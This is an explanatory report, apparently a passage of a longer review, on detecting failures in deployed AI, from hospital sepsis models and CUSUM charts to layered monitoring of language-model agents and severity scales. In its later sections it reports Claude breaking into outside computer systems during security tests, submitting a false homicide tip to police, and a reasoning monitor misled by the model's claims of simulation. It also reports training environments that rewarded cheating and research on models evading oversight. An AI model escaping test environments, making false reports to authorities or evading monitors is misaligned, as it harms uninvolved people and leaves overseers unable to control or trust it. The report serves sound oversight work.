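Changes in a model's outputs are just as ambiguous. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) compared the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Daily sepsis alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The model may have been right, because the hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. But nurses at the University of Michigan reported that the model was raising too many alerts, and the hospital paused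 them in April 2020. The alert count was enough to show that the hospital needed to decide what to do about the model, even without a measure of its accuracy.

Simple checks, such as counting how often a model runs, can be the most useful. The radiology department of the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, runs 17 algorithms of its own, more than 10,000 times a week in total. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report that the weekly run count of two of them dropped to zero. In one case, somebody had changed the label that a scanner attached to its images, so the software no longer sent them to the algorithm. Before the team began systematic monitoring in 2024, it often learned of such faults from radiologists whose results were missing.

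Another Mayo algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, kept crashing. Each complaint looked like a separate problem until the team compared them all in its annual review. Many of the crashes involved a new type of scanner, and the team traced them to the large images and thin slices that it often produced. The staff then stopped sending these images to the algorithm while colleagues developed a new algorithm.

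### A running sum of errors

Once labels arrive, the operator can measure errors directly, but must still distinguish a real rise in the error rate from chance variation without waiting too long. One way to do this is with a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which keeps a running sum of the evidence that the error rate has risen. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends this factory quality-control method for hospital AI.

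Suppose a model normally errs in 5% of cases and the hospital wants to know if the rate reaches 8%. Each labelled case changes the sum by the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at 8% than at 5%:

- An error adds ln(0.08 / 0.05) = 0.470.
- A correct case subtracts 0.032, because ln(0.92 / 0.95) = −0.032.

The sum never falls below zero. Otherwise, a long period of good performance would push it so low that it would hide a later failure. The hospital sets the alarm threshold at 4.

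At the normal error rate the sum tends to fall, so it stays near zero most of the time. At 8% it rises by an average of 0.08 × 0.470 − 0.92 × 0.032, or about 0.008 per case, so it needs roughly 500 labelled cases to reach 4. If the hospital handles 100 cases a day, that is five days of data. But if it takes 30 days to learn each outcome, the alarm comes about five weeks after the failure began. By then the model has handled about 3,500 cases and made about 105 more errors than it would have at the old rate. About 90 of those errors happened in the first 30 days, before the hospital had learned the outcome of any case handled since the failure began.

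Setting the alarm level to detect failures sooner also produces more false alarms. The table uses the same simple calculation for detection and a standard approximation for false alarms.

| Alarm level | Labelled cases needed to detect 8% | Days until the alarm, with the 30-day wait | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 370 | 34 | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 500 | 35 | 12 weeks |
| 5 | 620 | 36 | 8 months |
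| 6 | 740 | 37 | 22 months |

Here the hospital would do better with a level of 5 or 6, which would delay detection by a day or two but avoid most of the false alarms. With instant labels the choice would be harder, since level 6 takes twice as long as level 3 to detect a failure. These times are averages, and a single failure may take much more or less time to detect.

Larger changes show up sooner. Feng and colleagues simulated a model that forecasts blood pressure. At the thirtieth patient, they changed the relation between its inputs and the outcome, and the chart raised an alarm five patients later. That change was abrupt, and an error measured in units of blood pressure carries more information than a label of right or wrong.

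### Late and missing labels

Faster labels would help the hospital in this example more than a better chart. Feng and colleagues suggest monitoring a surrogate outcome, which arrives sooner and tends to change with the real one. For a model that predicts survival over 30 days, the operator could monitor how well it predicts survival over five days. A bank could similarly watch first missed payments instead of waiting for defaults. A surrogate can mislead if its link to the real outcome changes, but the result is usually an unnecessary investigation or a later alarm, and the operator still checks the real outcome when it arrives.

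Some predictions never receive a label showing whether they were correct. A bank does not learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can count bad loans but not wrongful refusals. A hospital has the same problem when it lets software report X-rays as normal without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists read a random sample of these images. This takes staff time, but it produces labels for cases that nobody would otherwise check.

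### Alerts that change the outcome

Alerts are meant to prompt action, which can change the outcomes used to judge the model. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would have become seriously ill. If doctors treat them all and prevent 30 of the illnesses, the records will contain 10 true alerts and 90 apparently false ones. The model's measured precision falls from 40% to 10% because the treatment it prompted prevented those illnesses. Feng and colleagues observe that the more effective an algorithm is, the faster it will seem to deteriorate.

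The error can also go the other way. Researchers often define sepsis partly by what doctors did, such as ordering a blood culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, it helps create the sepsis label that is then used to count the alert as correct.

The cleanest remedy is to withhold the predictions for a random group of patients and track their outcomes, but a hospital may find this unethical. The alternative is a statistical correction, which depends on assumptions. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that a CUSUM chart can ignore treated patients if either the recorded data account for every factor that affects both a doctor's decision to treat and the patient's risk, or the bias from those decisions stays constant over time. Even then, the chart is poor at detecting the failure if doctors treat nearly everyone in the group where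 the model has gone wrong. The problem was still a research topic in June 2026, when *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) applied causal inference methods to it.

### Subgroups and false alarms

An overall error rate can hide a serious failure in a small group. If a group makes up 2% of patients and its error rate jumps from 5% to 25%, the overall rate rises only to 5.4%. With the alarm threshold at 4, the chart above would take about 4,000 cases on average to raise an alarm, half as many as it would take to raise a false one if nothing were wrong. A separate chart for the group would take about 43 cases, but at two cases from the group a day, that is still three weeks, plus the wait for outcomes.

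*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports failures like this in a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. One hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. After each change, the model's AUROC was 0.12 lower for patients with respiratory diseases. After the BNP change, it was also 0.26 lower for patients with diseases of the nervous system. An upgrade of a third test, for troponin, produced no detectable shift. It would have been hard to predict which change would matter, or for which patients. Kore and colleagues saw the same pattern in X-rays, where average scores moved by less than 3% while the scores for individual conditions moved more.

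Monitoring every input for every group can produce so many false alarms that staff will soon stop reading them. An operator who tests 20 inputs at five hospitals every week runs 100 tests a week. At the 5% significance level, about five of them will raise an alarm when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of a week with no false alarm is 0.6%.

A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that each must reach 0.05%. Most weeks then pass without a false alarm, but real changes become harder to detect, especially in small groups. The detectors in Kore and colleagues' study had no such correction, so some of their alarms may be due to chance. It is probably better to choose beforehand a few groups and inputs that justify an immediate alarm, and leave the rest for periodic review. The Mayo team does roughly this, with automatic emails for technical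 failures, weekly dashboards for drift and a yearly review of each algorithm.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods aim to estimate a model's accuracy before any labels arrive. One uses the model's own probabilities, as *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) explains. If a model flags ten patients and gives each an 80% risk, the analyst expects eight correct alerts and two false ones. Adding up these expected counts across all cases gives an estimate of each kind of error.

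Another method, importance weighting, estimates the current error rate by reweighting old cases with known outcomes to match the current mix of cases. Suppose the model errs for 15% of patients over 80 and 4% of everyone else. If the share of patients over 80 grows from 10% to 20%, the estimated error rate rises from 5.1% to 6.2%.

Both assume that a patient with given characteristics still has the same risk as before, an assumption that *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes as common to the field. The method fails when that risk changes, which is what the operator most needs to know about. If the true risk of those ten flagged patients has dropped to 40%, only four alerts are correct, but the estimate is still eight.

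Operators cannot determine a model's error rate from unlabelled data alone, however much they collect. Suppose a sepsis model starts receiving records from more patients with a fever. A harmless virus may be going round, leaving the sepsis risk for any given set of symptoms unchanged. Or sepsis may have become more common, with the same symptoms as before, so a feverish patient is now more likely to have it. The incoming records could be identical in both cases, but the model's error rate would differ. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that any method that is right under one of these assumptions is wrong under the other. An estimate made without labels can help an operator decide when to collect some, but it is a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

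### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a failing hospital model is a sepsis model that Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital software, released in 2018. No one has shown that the model drifted. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, and it gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. However, the alerts identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of the sepsis cases.

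University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes to identify cases and dated onset to when a doctor intervened, so the model learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. The Michigan team excluded scores from after that point because an alert is of little use once treatment has begun. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. That would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases.

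The model was also weak outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 patients or stays and found an AUROC of 0.65. If the model was this weak from its first day, a drift monitor that used the first months as its reference would have detected no problem. A hospital has to test a model on its own patients before it can know what normal performance is.

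Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at all four. The study found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond what the groups' different sepsis rates would explain. But to catch 60% of cases, one site had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could get very different results. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

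Alerts may have influenced the labels here too. The team's main evidence against this is that sepsis rates did not change after the switch, and that all four sites had already used the old version's alerts. This suggests that switching versions did not affect the labels, but it does not rule out an effect that both versions share.

A model's measured performance also depends on how its predictions are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* measured an AUROC of 0.86 for the second version when each hospital stay counted once, but 0.62 when every score counted. Counting every score gave about 24 false alerts for each true one, which is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

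### What hospitals and regulators do now

Many hospitals do not check whether their models are failing. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national survey in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, most of them without continuous drift detection. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, the strongest evidence on live monitoring comes from a few studies, mostly in rich countries and weighted towards radiology.

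There is also no agreement on who should monitor the models. A supplier can pool data from many hospitals and so detect a rare failure sooner, but Feng and colleagues point out that it would be judging its own product. They expect hospitals and suppliers to share the task, and want an independent body to run national monitoring.

US regulators encourage monitoring more than they require it. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance recommending a monitoring plan for devices with AI, as MedTech Dive reports. Later that year the FDA asked the public how to measure such devices' performance in real use. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that this request neither set nor proposed expectations for manufacturers. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists forthcoming frameworks for real-world performance among the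 agency's 2026 priorities.

In April 2026, bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies and aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers validation and monitoring, but RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the agencies as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The guidance applies to a large bank's credit model, but Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* reports that it excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it does not cover how a bank should monitor a language model it uses to assess loan applications.

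## How do operators notice abnormal behaviour in language models and agents?

A hospital can eventually compare a sepsis score with what happened to the patient. Operators can seldom check a language model's answers or an agent's actions against a known outcome, and these can go wrong in many more ways than a score can. A chatbot might give dangerous advice or refuse a harmless question, and an agent might delete files or send a message that nobody asked for. Drift statistics can show that the average answer has changed, but they will not reveal one bad session (a whole conversation or task) among a million. Operators therefore also look for individual sessions that went wrong.

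### Layers of monitoring

Providers combine several automated checks, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. Fast classifiers screen what users send and what the model returns during the session. Flagged exchanges go to heavier classifiers, which spend more computing time on each. Other monitors periodically search the stored logs for failures that the fast classifiers cannot detect. For these practices, Sidhu and colleagues cite, among other sources, OpenAI's 2026 account of how it monitors its internal coding agents. Reports from users, staff and outsiders supplement the automated checks.

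| Layer | What it covers | What it misses | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifiers | Each message or action as it happens | Harm that builds up over many harmless-looking steps | Before the answer or action takes effect |
| Review of flagged sessions | The whole session, in context | Anything the fast classifiers did not flag | Soon afterwards |
| Searches of stored logs | Old sessions as well as new ones | Anything that nobody stored or thought to search for | Days to months later |
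| Reports from people | Consequences outside the system | Harm that nobody notices or connects with AI | At any time, often late |

With an agent, the fast layer can block actions as well as messages. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier the company built after its model Claude broke into real outside computer systems during security tests. It checks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

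In September 2026 Anthropic reported how its monitors would have handled three of these break-ins. The new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The security classifiers on one of its public models, which the company had deliberately left out of the tests, would have blocked all three break-ins, and the classifiers that monitor its coding product when it runs unattended would have blocked two. Offline monitors that check the model's written reasoning also caught two, but missed the case that worried Anthropic most. There, the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

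Anthropic built the blocking classifier in response to these incidents, so its success on them is weak evidence that it would catch new kinds of failure. Researchers are studying whether models could learn to evade oversight. If models can, catch rates measured on ordinary failures will overstate how well oversight works.

Adding a second monitor helps most when it relies on different evidence from the first. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of incidents and operators investigate an alert from either. If the misses are independent, only 1% of incidents will get past both. If both monitors rely on the same misleading text, they could miss the same 10%, and the second would catch no additional incidents.

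### Why most alerts are false

Serious misbehaviour is rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false positives. Suppose that 10 of a million sessions contain a real incident, and that a classifier catches 90% of the incidents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions. It raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real.

For half of its alerts to be real, this classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 111,000. It is usually easier to add another check. Suppose a slower review keeps 95% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones:

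| Stage | Real incidents | Harmless sessions | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the fast classifier | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the slower review | 8.6 | 10 | 46% |

If a person needs ten minutes for each alert, the slower review cuts the person's work from 168 hours to about three, but it also lowers the catch rate from 90% to about 86%. The slower review cannot recover the incident that the classifier missed, because it never receives that session.

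This result depends on the two stages making unrelated mistakes. The 1,000 false alerts are sessions that looked suspicious to the fast classifier, such as a security engineer's legitimate questions about malware, and they may look suspicious to the slower reviewer too. If the slower reviewer keeps 20% of them instead of 1%, about 200 false alerts remain and only 4% of the remaining alerts are real. An operator should therefore test the slower reviewer on sessions that the fast classifier flagged, because a test on ordinary sessions would make it look much more accurate than it is.

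The share of alerts that are true also depends on how common incidents are, so it can rise when the monitored system gets worse, even if the monitor has not improved. With 100 real incidents in the million sessions instead of 10, the same two stages would leave about 86 true alerts and 10 false ones.

### Searches of stored transcripts

In a log review in July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, the stored records of sessions, from security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It used an AI agent so that it could disclose any incidents quickly. The agent found three break-ins, but the search missed a set of transcripts from sessions that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. The missing transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January.

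The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including everything from its dangerous-capability testing team, many non-security evaluations, training runs, and the logs of subagents (agents that work for other agents). A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

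At one minute per transcript, reviewing the 9.2 million transcripts by hand would have taken about 153,000 hours, or some 77 years of full-time work for one person. An operator at this scale has to use one AI system to check another, so the accuracy of its review depends on the checker's error rate.

The search found the four known incidents again, which was a useful but small test of it. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also similar, since all came from tests that the same outside partner had built. The search is good evidence that Anthropic's stored transcripts did not contain dozens more break-ins of this kind. It provides much less evidence about misbehaviour that leaves no web address in the record, or about milder cases, some of which the company disclosed a month later.

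Before these incidents, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works well for estimating how common a frequent fault is, but it often misses rare ones. An operator that reviews 5% of sessions has a 95% chance of missing an incident that occurs in a single session. One of the four break-ins involved four separate runs of the same test, and a 5% sample would have had only about a 19% chance of including at least one of them.

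### The false police tip

One of the milder cases took place on 18 July 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had been told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled in the form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website contained no description of the killer.

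Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the message in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. They put the delay in detecting and reporting the tip at two months and called it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. The company judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

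Claude's false homicide tip to Philadelphia police would have been hard for many monitors to catch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. A monitor that compared each action with this list could easily have let the tip through. The form also worked as designed, so nothing crashed. A reviewer would have had to consider that a language model cannot have witnessed anything on a Philadelphia street to recognise the problem from the text alone.

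A simpler rule would have been to require approval before an agent sends anything to an outside organisation. Software could check this easily because the rule depends on the type of action, and no one would have to judge whether the message is true. But the rule would also stop many harmless submissions, which matters less in a test than in a product.

The spam filter kept the false tip from detectives, but it also removed the most likely source of an outside complaint. If an officer had read the message and followed it up, the police might have discovered the problem in July. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these".

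### What people notice and monitors miss

The best figures on human and automated detection come from Microsoft's cloud services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares incidents in the company's generative AI services with those in its other services from June 2020 to February 2024. Sidhu and colleagues took their 38.3% figure from this study.

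| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people raised | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors raised | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among incidents that people raised | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors raised | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to contain an incident, in relative units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

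Part of the gap arose because the AI services were new. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from tools for other kinds of software. Another cause may not go away with time. Bad answers raise no error message, so users were often the ones who reported them.

Engineers contained incidents faster when a monitor had raised them, partly because the alert often came with diagnostic data and a link to a troubleshooting guide. Monitors also sent 90.7% of their incidents to the right team at the first attempt, while 14.3% of the incidents that people reported had to move to another team. Operators can give human reports some of the same advantages, for instance with a button that attaches the session number and software version to a complaint.

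These results apply only partly to agents that misbehave. Of the severe incidents Chen and colleagues studied in detail, about half involved slow or degraded service and only 14.5% involved invalid output. Outages are easier to detect automatically. One Microsoft monitor raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour, but no equivalent threshold exists for a false police tip. The data also end in early 2024 and come from a single company, so the 38.3% is not a current figure for AI in general.

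A false alarm figure can mean either the share of alerts that were wrong or the share of harmless sessions that were flagged. Chen and colleagues report the share of alerts that were wrong, which was 11.0% for monitors of generative AI. In the example of a million sessions, the fast classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless sessions, yet 99% of its alerts were wrong. A vendor may quote the smaller figure, although the larger one matters more to the people who have to read the alerts.

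Operators can roughly estimate how many incidents went unnoticed by comparing the list of incidents that monitors found with the list that people reported. Suppose monitors find 60 incidents, people report 40, and 20 are on both lists. Monitors found half of the incidents that people reported. If they also found half of all incidents, there were 120 in total. The two lists together contain 80, so about 40 went unnoticed. The true number is probably higher, because obvious incidents are likely to be on both lists and subtle ones on neither.

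### What developers say they monitor

Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the public safety frameworks of eleven AI developers in July 2026. They counted a practice as present only if the documents described it explicitly:

| Practice | Developers that describe it explicitly, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Payments for reporting flaws ("bug bounties") | 8 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 |
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 |
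| Channels for reporting problems | 6 |
| Escalation and whistleblowing routes | 4 |
| Ways to trace AI output after it has left the system | 2 |

The other five developers mentioned output monitoring only in vague or general terms. About half of the eleven described a dedicated process for investigating and responding to incidents. Meta's framework had no explicit entry in any category, because it deals mainly with assessing risks before release.

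The survey covers published documents, so a gap in the table may mean only that a company has not described its practice. It also compares which channels exist but does not assess how well or how quickly they work. Bug bounties are the most common practice. They give security researchers a reason to look for flaws, but they do little for a patient or a police department that has never heard of the programme and may not know that an AI system was involved.

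### Alert fatigue

People who read hundreds of false alerts tend to start dismissing real ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. Something similar happened in Michigan, where nurses found the sepsis model too noisy and the hospital paused it. In the example of a million sessions, if tired reviewers dismiss a third of the true alerts, they catch only six of the nine incidents that the classifier flagged.

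A more sensitive monitor can lead an operator to find fewer incidents. Suppose the fast classifier has no slower review behind it, and the staff have time to read only 200 of its 1,009 alerts. If they choose at random, they will find about two of the nine real incidents. A stricter classifier that caught only 70% of incidents but wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless sessions would raise 107 alerts. The staff could read them all and would find seven incidents. Reading the most serious-looking alerts first would narrow the difference, provided that the scores used to rank them are reliable.

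Anthropic had a similar problem with its training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models learn by trial and error. Automated monitors flagged environments that were broken or that rewarded cheating, and a person had to decide on each one. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use too long. In April it stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them during that time. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

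Fatigue may not explain those dismissals, but they show that an operator should measure its reviewers' error rate as well as its software's. It can slip known bad sessions into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, or have a second person re-read a random sample of dismissed alerts. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that operators regularly recheck their alerts' sensitivity and balance false positives against missed incidents.

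### Time to detection

How long an incident goes unnoticed often determines how much harm it does. The usual measure is the mean time to detection, the average delay between the start of an incident and its discovery. Sidhu and colleagues suggest setting a target for it based on how risky the system is.

Mean time to detection can be misleading because it leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet. Suppose an operator detected ten incidents this year, each after one hour, then searched its old logs and found an eleventh that was seven months old. Anthropic's January break-in was that old when staff discovered it in August. The operator's mean would jump from one hour to about 19 days, even though it now knows more than before. A manager judged on the mean would have a reason not to search. It is better to report the median and the longest delay, and to list separately the incidents found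 by searching old logs.

Detecting an agent's abnormal behaviour within an hour could prevent much of the harm. According to Anthropic, the test runs in which Claude broke into outside systems each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. An alert within an hour of the agent reaching the internet might have allowed someone to stop it before it did any damage. The police tip was a single form, so an alert even a minute after it was sent would have come too late to prevent it, but Anthropic could still have withdrawn the tip and apologised the same day.

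Only a check that runs before the action can prevent harm of that sort, but each false positive then interrupts somebody's work. At the error rate in the earlier example, an operator would halt about 1,000 harmless sessions in every million. This may be acceptable for payments, deleted records or messages to the police, which are hard to undo. For a draft that a person will read before anyone uses it, a review later the same day is probably enough.

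## How is severity graded?

Once an alert is confirmed, someone must judge how bad the event is. Hospitals, airlines, nuclear plants and software companies all have scales for this. The same event can rank high on one scale and at the bottom of another, mostly because the scales measure different things.

Suppose a hospital's AI tool recommends 50 mg of morphine by injection for a patient who should get 5 mg. In one case, a nurse notices the mistake and gives 5 mg. In another, nobody notices, and the patient gets 50 mg, becomes drowsy and breathes too slowly, receives an antidote, and recovers the same day.

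### What goes into a grade

A severity grade usually combines several of these quantities, often without making clear which ones:

| Quantity | Nurse stops the dose | Patient gets the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | None | Temporary |
| Potential harm | Death | Death |
| Number affected | No one so far | One patient so far |
| Reversibility | Nothing to reverse | Full recovery |
| Duration | None | Several hours |
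| Still spreading? | Yes, while the tool runs | Yes, while the tool runs |

A scale based on actual harm will grade an event that injures someone very differently from a near miss that could have caused the same injury, while a scale based on potential harm should grade them alike. The OECD avoids this problem by using a separate scale for each kind of harm. Perset and Aranda divide actual harm into incidents, serious incidents and disasters, and potential harm into hazards and serious hazards. An older severity field in the AI Incident Database combines actual and potential harm. Its "severe" level includes events in which a few people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed", so the grade alone does not show whether anyone was hurt.

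The number of people affected can be hard to determine from an incident record. Mengesha and colleagues counted twelve database entries from 2025 on chatbots and self-harm, which together covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. Six entries concerned individual people, three reported safety tests of chatbots, and three were composite accounts, one based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

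*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) also separates reversibility into several parts: whether anyone can contain the event, regain control, restore the technical systems and return society to its earlier state. If thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the company can close the security hole within a day, but it cannot get the copies back.

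In the first hour, the most important question is often whether the event is still spreading. If a software update moved a decimal point in a dosing tool, every patient whose dose the tool calculates is at risk until someone switches it off.

### Response grades and statistical grades

Some grades determine how fast people respond. *Create Incident Scoring and Prioritization Schema*, a security control from the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS), tells organisations to score incidents by "known or potential impact" and to use the score to set the frequency of status updates and the rules for escalation. The US government also scores cyber incidents. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national cyber policies, officials score several factors, take a weighted average between 0 and 100, and convert it into a priority from "baseline" to "emergency".

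Averaging factor scores can hide one extreme score. With five equally weighted factors, an event that scores 100 on one and 10 on the rest averages 28. An operator who wants a single extreme factor to trigger a fast response should grade severity by the highest score instead.

Severity grades used for statistics help people see whether harm is rising or falling. These grades can wait until the facts are known, and their criteria need to stay the same from year to year. A grade that guides the response to an incident has to be quick and should err on the high side, because lowering it later is easy. If one grade serves both purposes, cautious early grades will inflate the yearly figures. Staff may also hesitate to declare a top-level incident if their managers' bonuses depend on having few of them.

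Keeping two grades is therefore better. While the morphine tool is running, the hospital should respond as quickly to the stopped dose as to the overdose, but its yearly count of injured patients should include only the overdose.

### The main scales

US hospitals commonly grade medication errors with an index from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). Its categories depend on how far the error got and what it did to the patient:

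- A: circumstances could cause an error, but none has happened.
- B: an error happened but did not reach the patient.
- C: the error reached the patient and did no harm.
- D: the patient needed monitoring to confirm that there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it.
- E: the patient suffered temporary harm and needed treatment.
- F: the patient suffered temporary harm and needed a hospital stay or a longer one.
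- G: the patient suffered permanent harm.
- H: the patient needed treatment to stay alive.
- I: the patient died.

The dose that the nurse stopped is graded B, and the overdose is graded E. If the patient had needed a ventilator, the grade would be H, which is further along the index than permanent harm, even if the patient recovered fully. The grade does not account for potential harm, so stopped doses of morphine and of a mild antacid are both graded B.

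Aviation grades risks with a matrix, which ICAO sets out in its safety management manual. A letter gives the severity of the outcome that people fear, from A (catastrophic) to E (negligible), and a number gives its likelihood:

| Likelihood | A Catastrophic | B Hazardous | C Major | D Minor | E Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Frequent | Intolerable | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
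| 4 Occasional | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 3 Remote | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable |
| 2 Improbable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 1 Extremely improbable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

"Tolerable" means that the organisation may continue operating if it controls the risk. Level A is for a destroyed aircraft or several deaths, so a dose that could kill one patient fits level B best. If the hospital thinks such a dose is unlikely to get past its staff, the grade is 3B. The matrix grades the underlying hazard, so an event changes the grade only if it reveals something about that hazard. The overdose leaves the severity at B, but it shows that the staff's checks can fail. That may raise the likelihood to 4, and 4B is intolerable.

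The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) helps authorities tell the public how serious an event is. Level 0 is a deviation without safety significance, 1 is an anomaly, 2 is an incident and 3 is a serious incident. Level 4 is an accident with local consequences, 5 is an accident with wider consequences, 6 is a serious accident and 7 is a major accident. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. Experts rate the effects on people and the environment, the damage to barriers and controls inside the facility, and the weakening of its layers of protection. The highest rating becomes the grade. A harmless event can be graded no higher than level 3, even if protection failed.

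INES was not designed for drug errors, so it applies to the morphine dose only by analogy. If the nurse was the last remaining safeguard, the stopped dose would rate about 2. The overdose would rate 3, the level that includes non-fatal radiation injuries.

Software companies usually number their levels from 1, the worst, to 4 or 5, and each company writes its own definitions. Typically, level 1 means the service is down for most customers or has lost their data, and engineers get a call at any hour. Level 2 means an important function has failed, level 3 means users can work around the fault, and level 4 means the fault is cosmetic. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes a similar scale for AI incidents in sectors such as telecommunications and energy. Its levels are "low" for brief slowdowns, "moderate"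 for regional outages, "high" for major loss of service, and "critical" for nationwide outages.

A tool that is fast and available but wrong about one patient rates very low on both of these scales. A hospital that uses numbered levels needs an extra rule, such as classifying any AI error that could kill a patient as level 1 until the tool is turned off.

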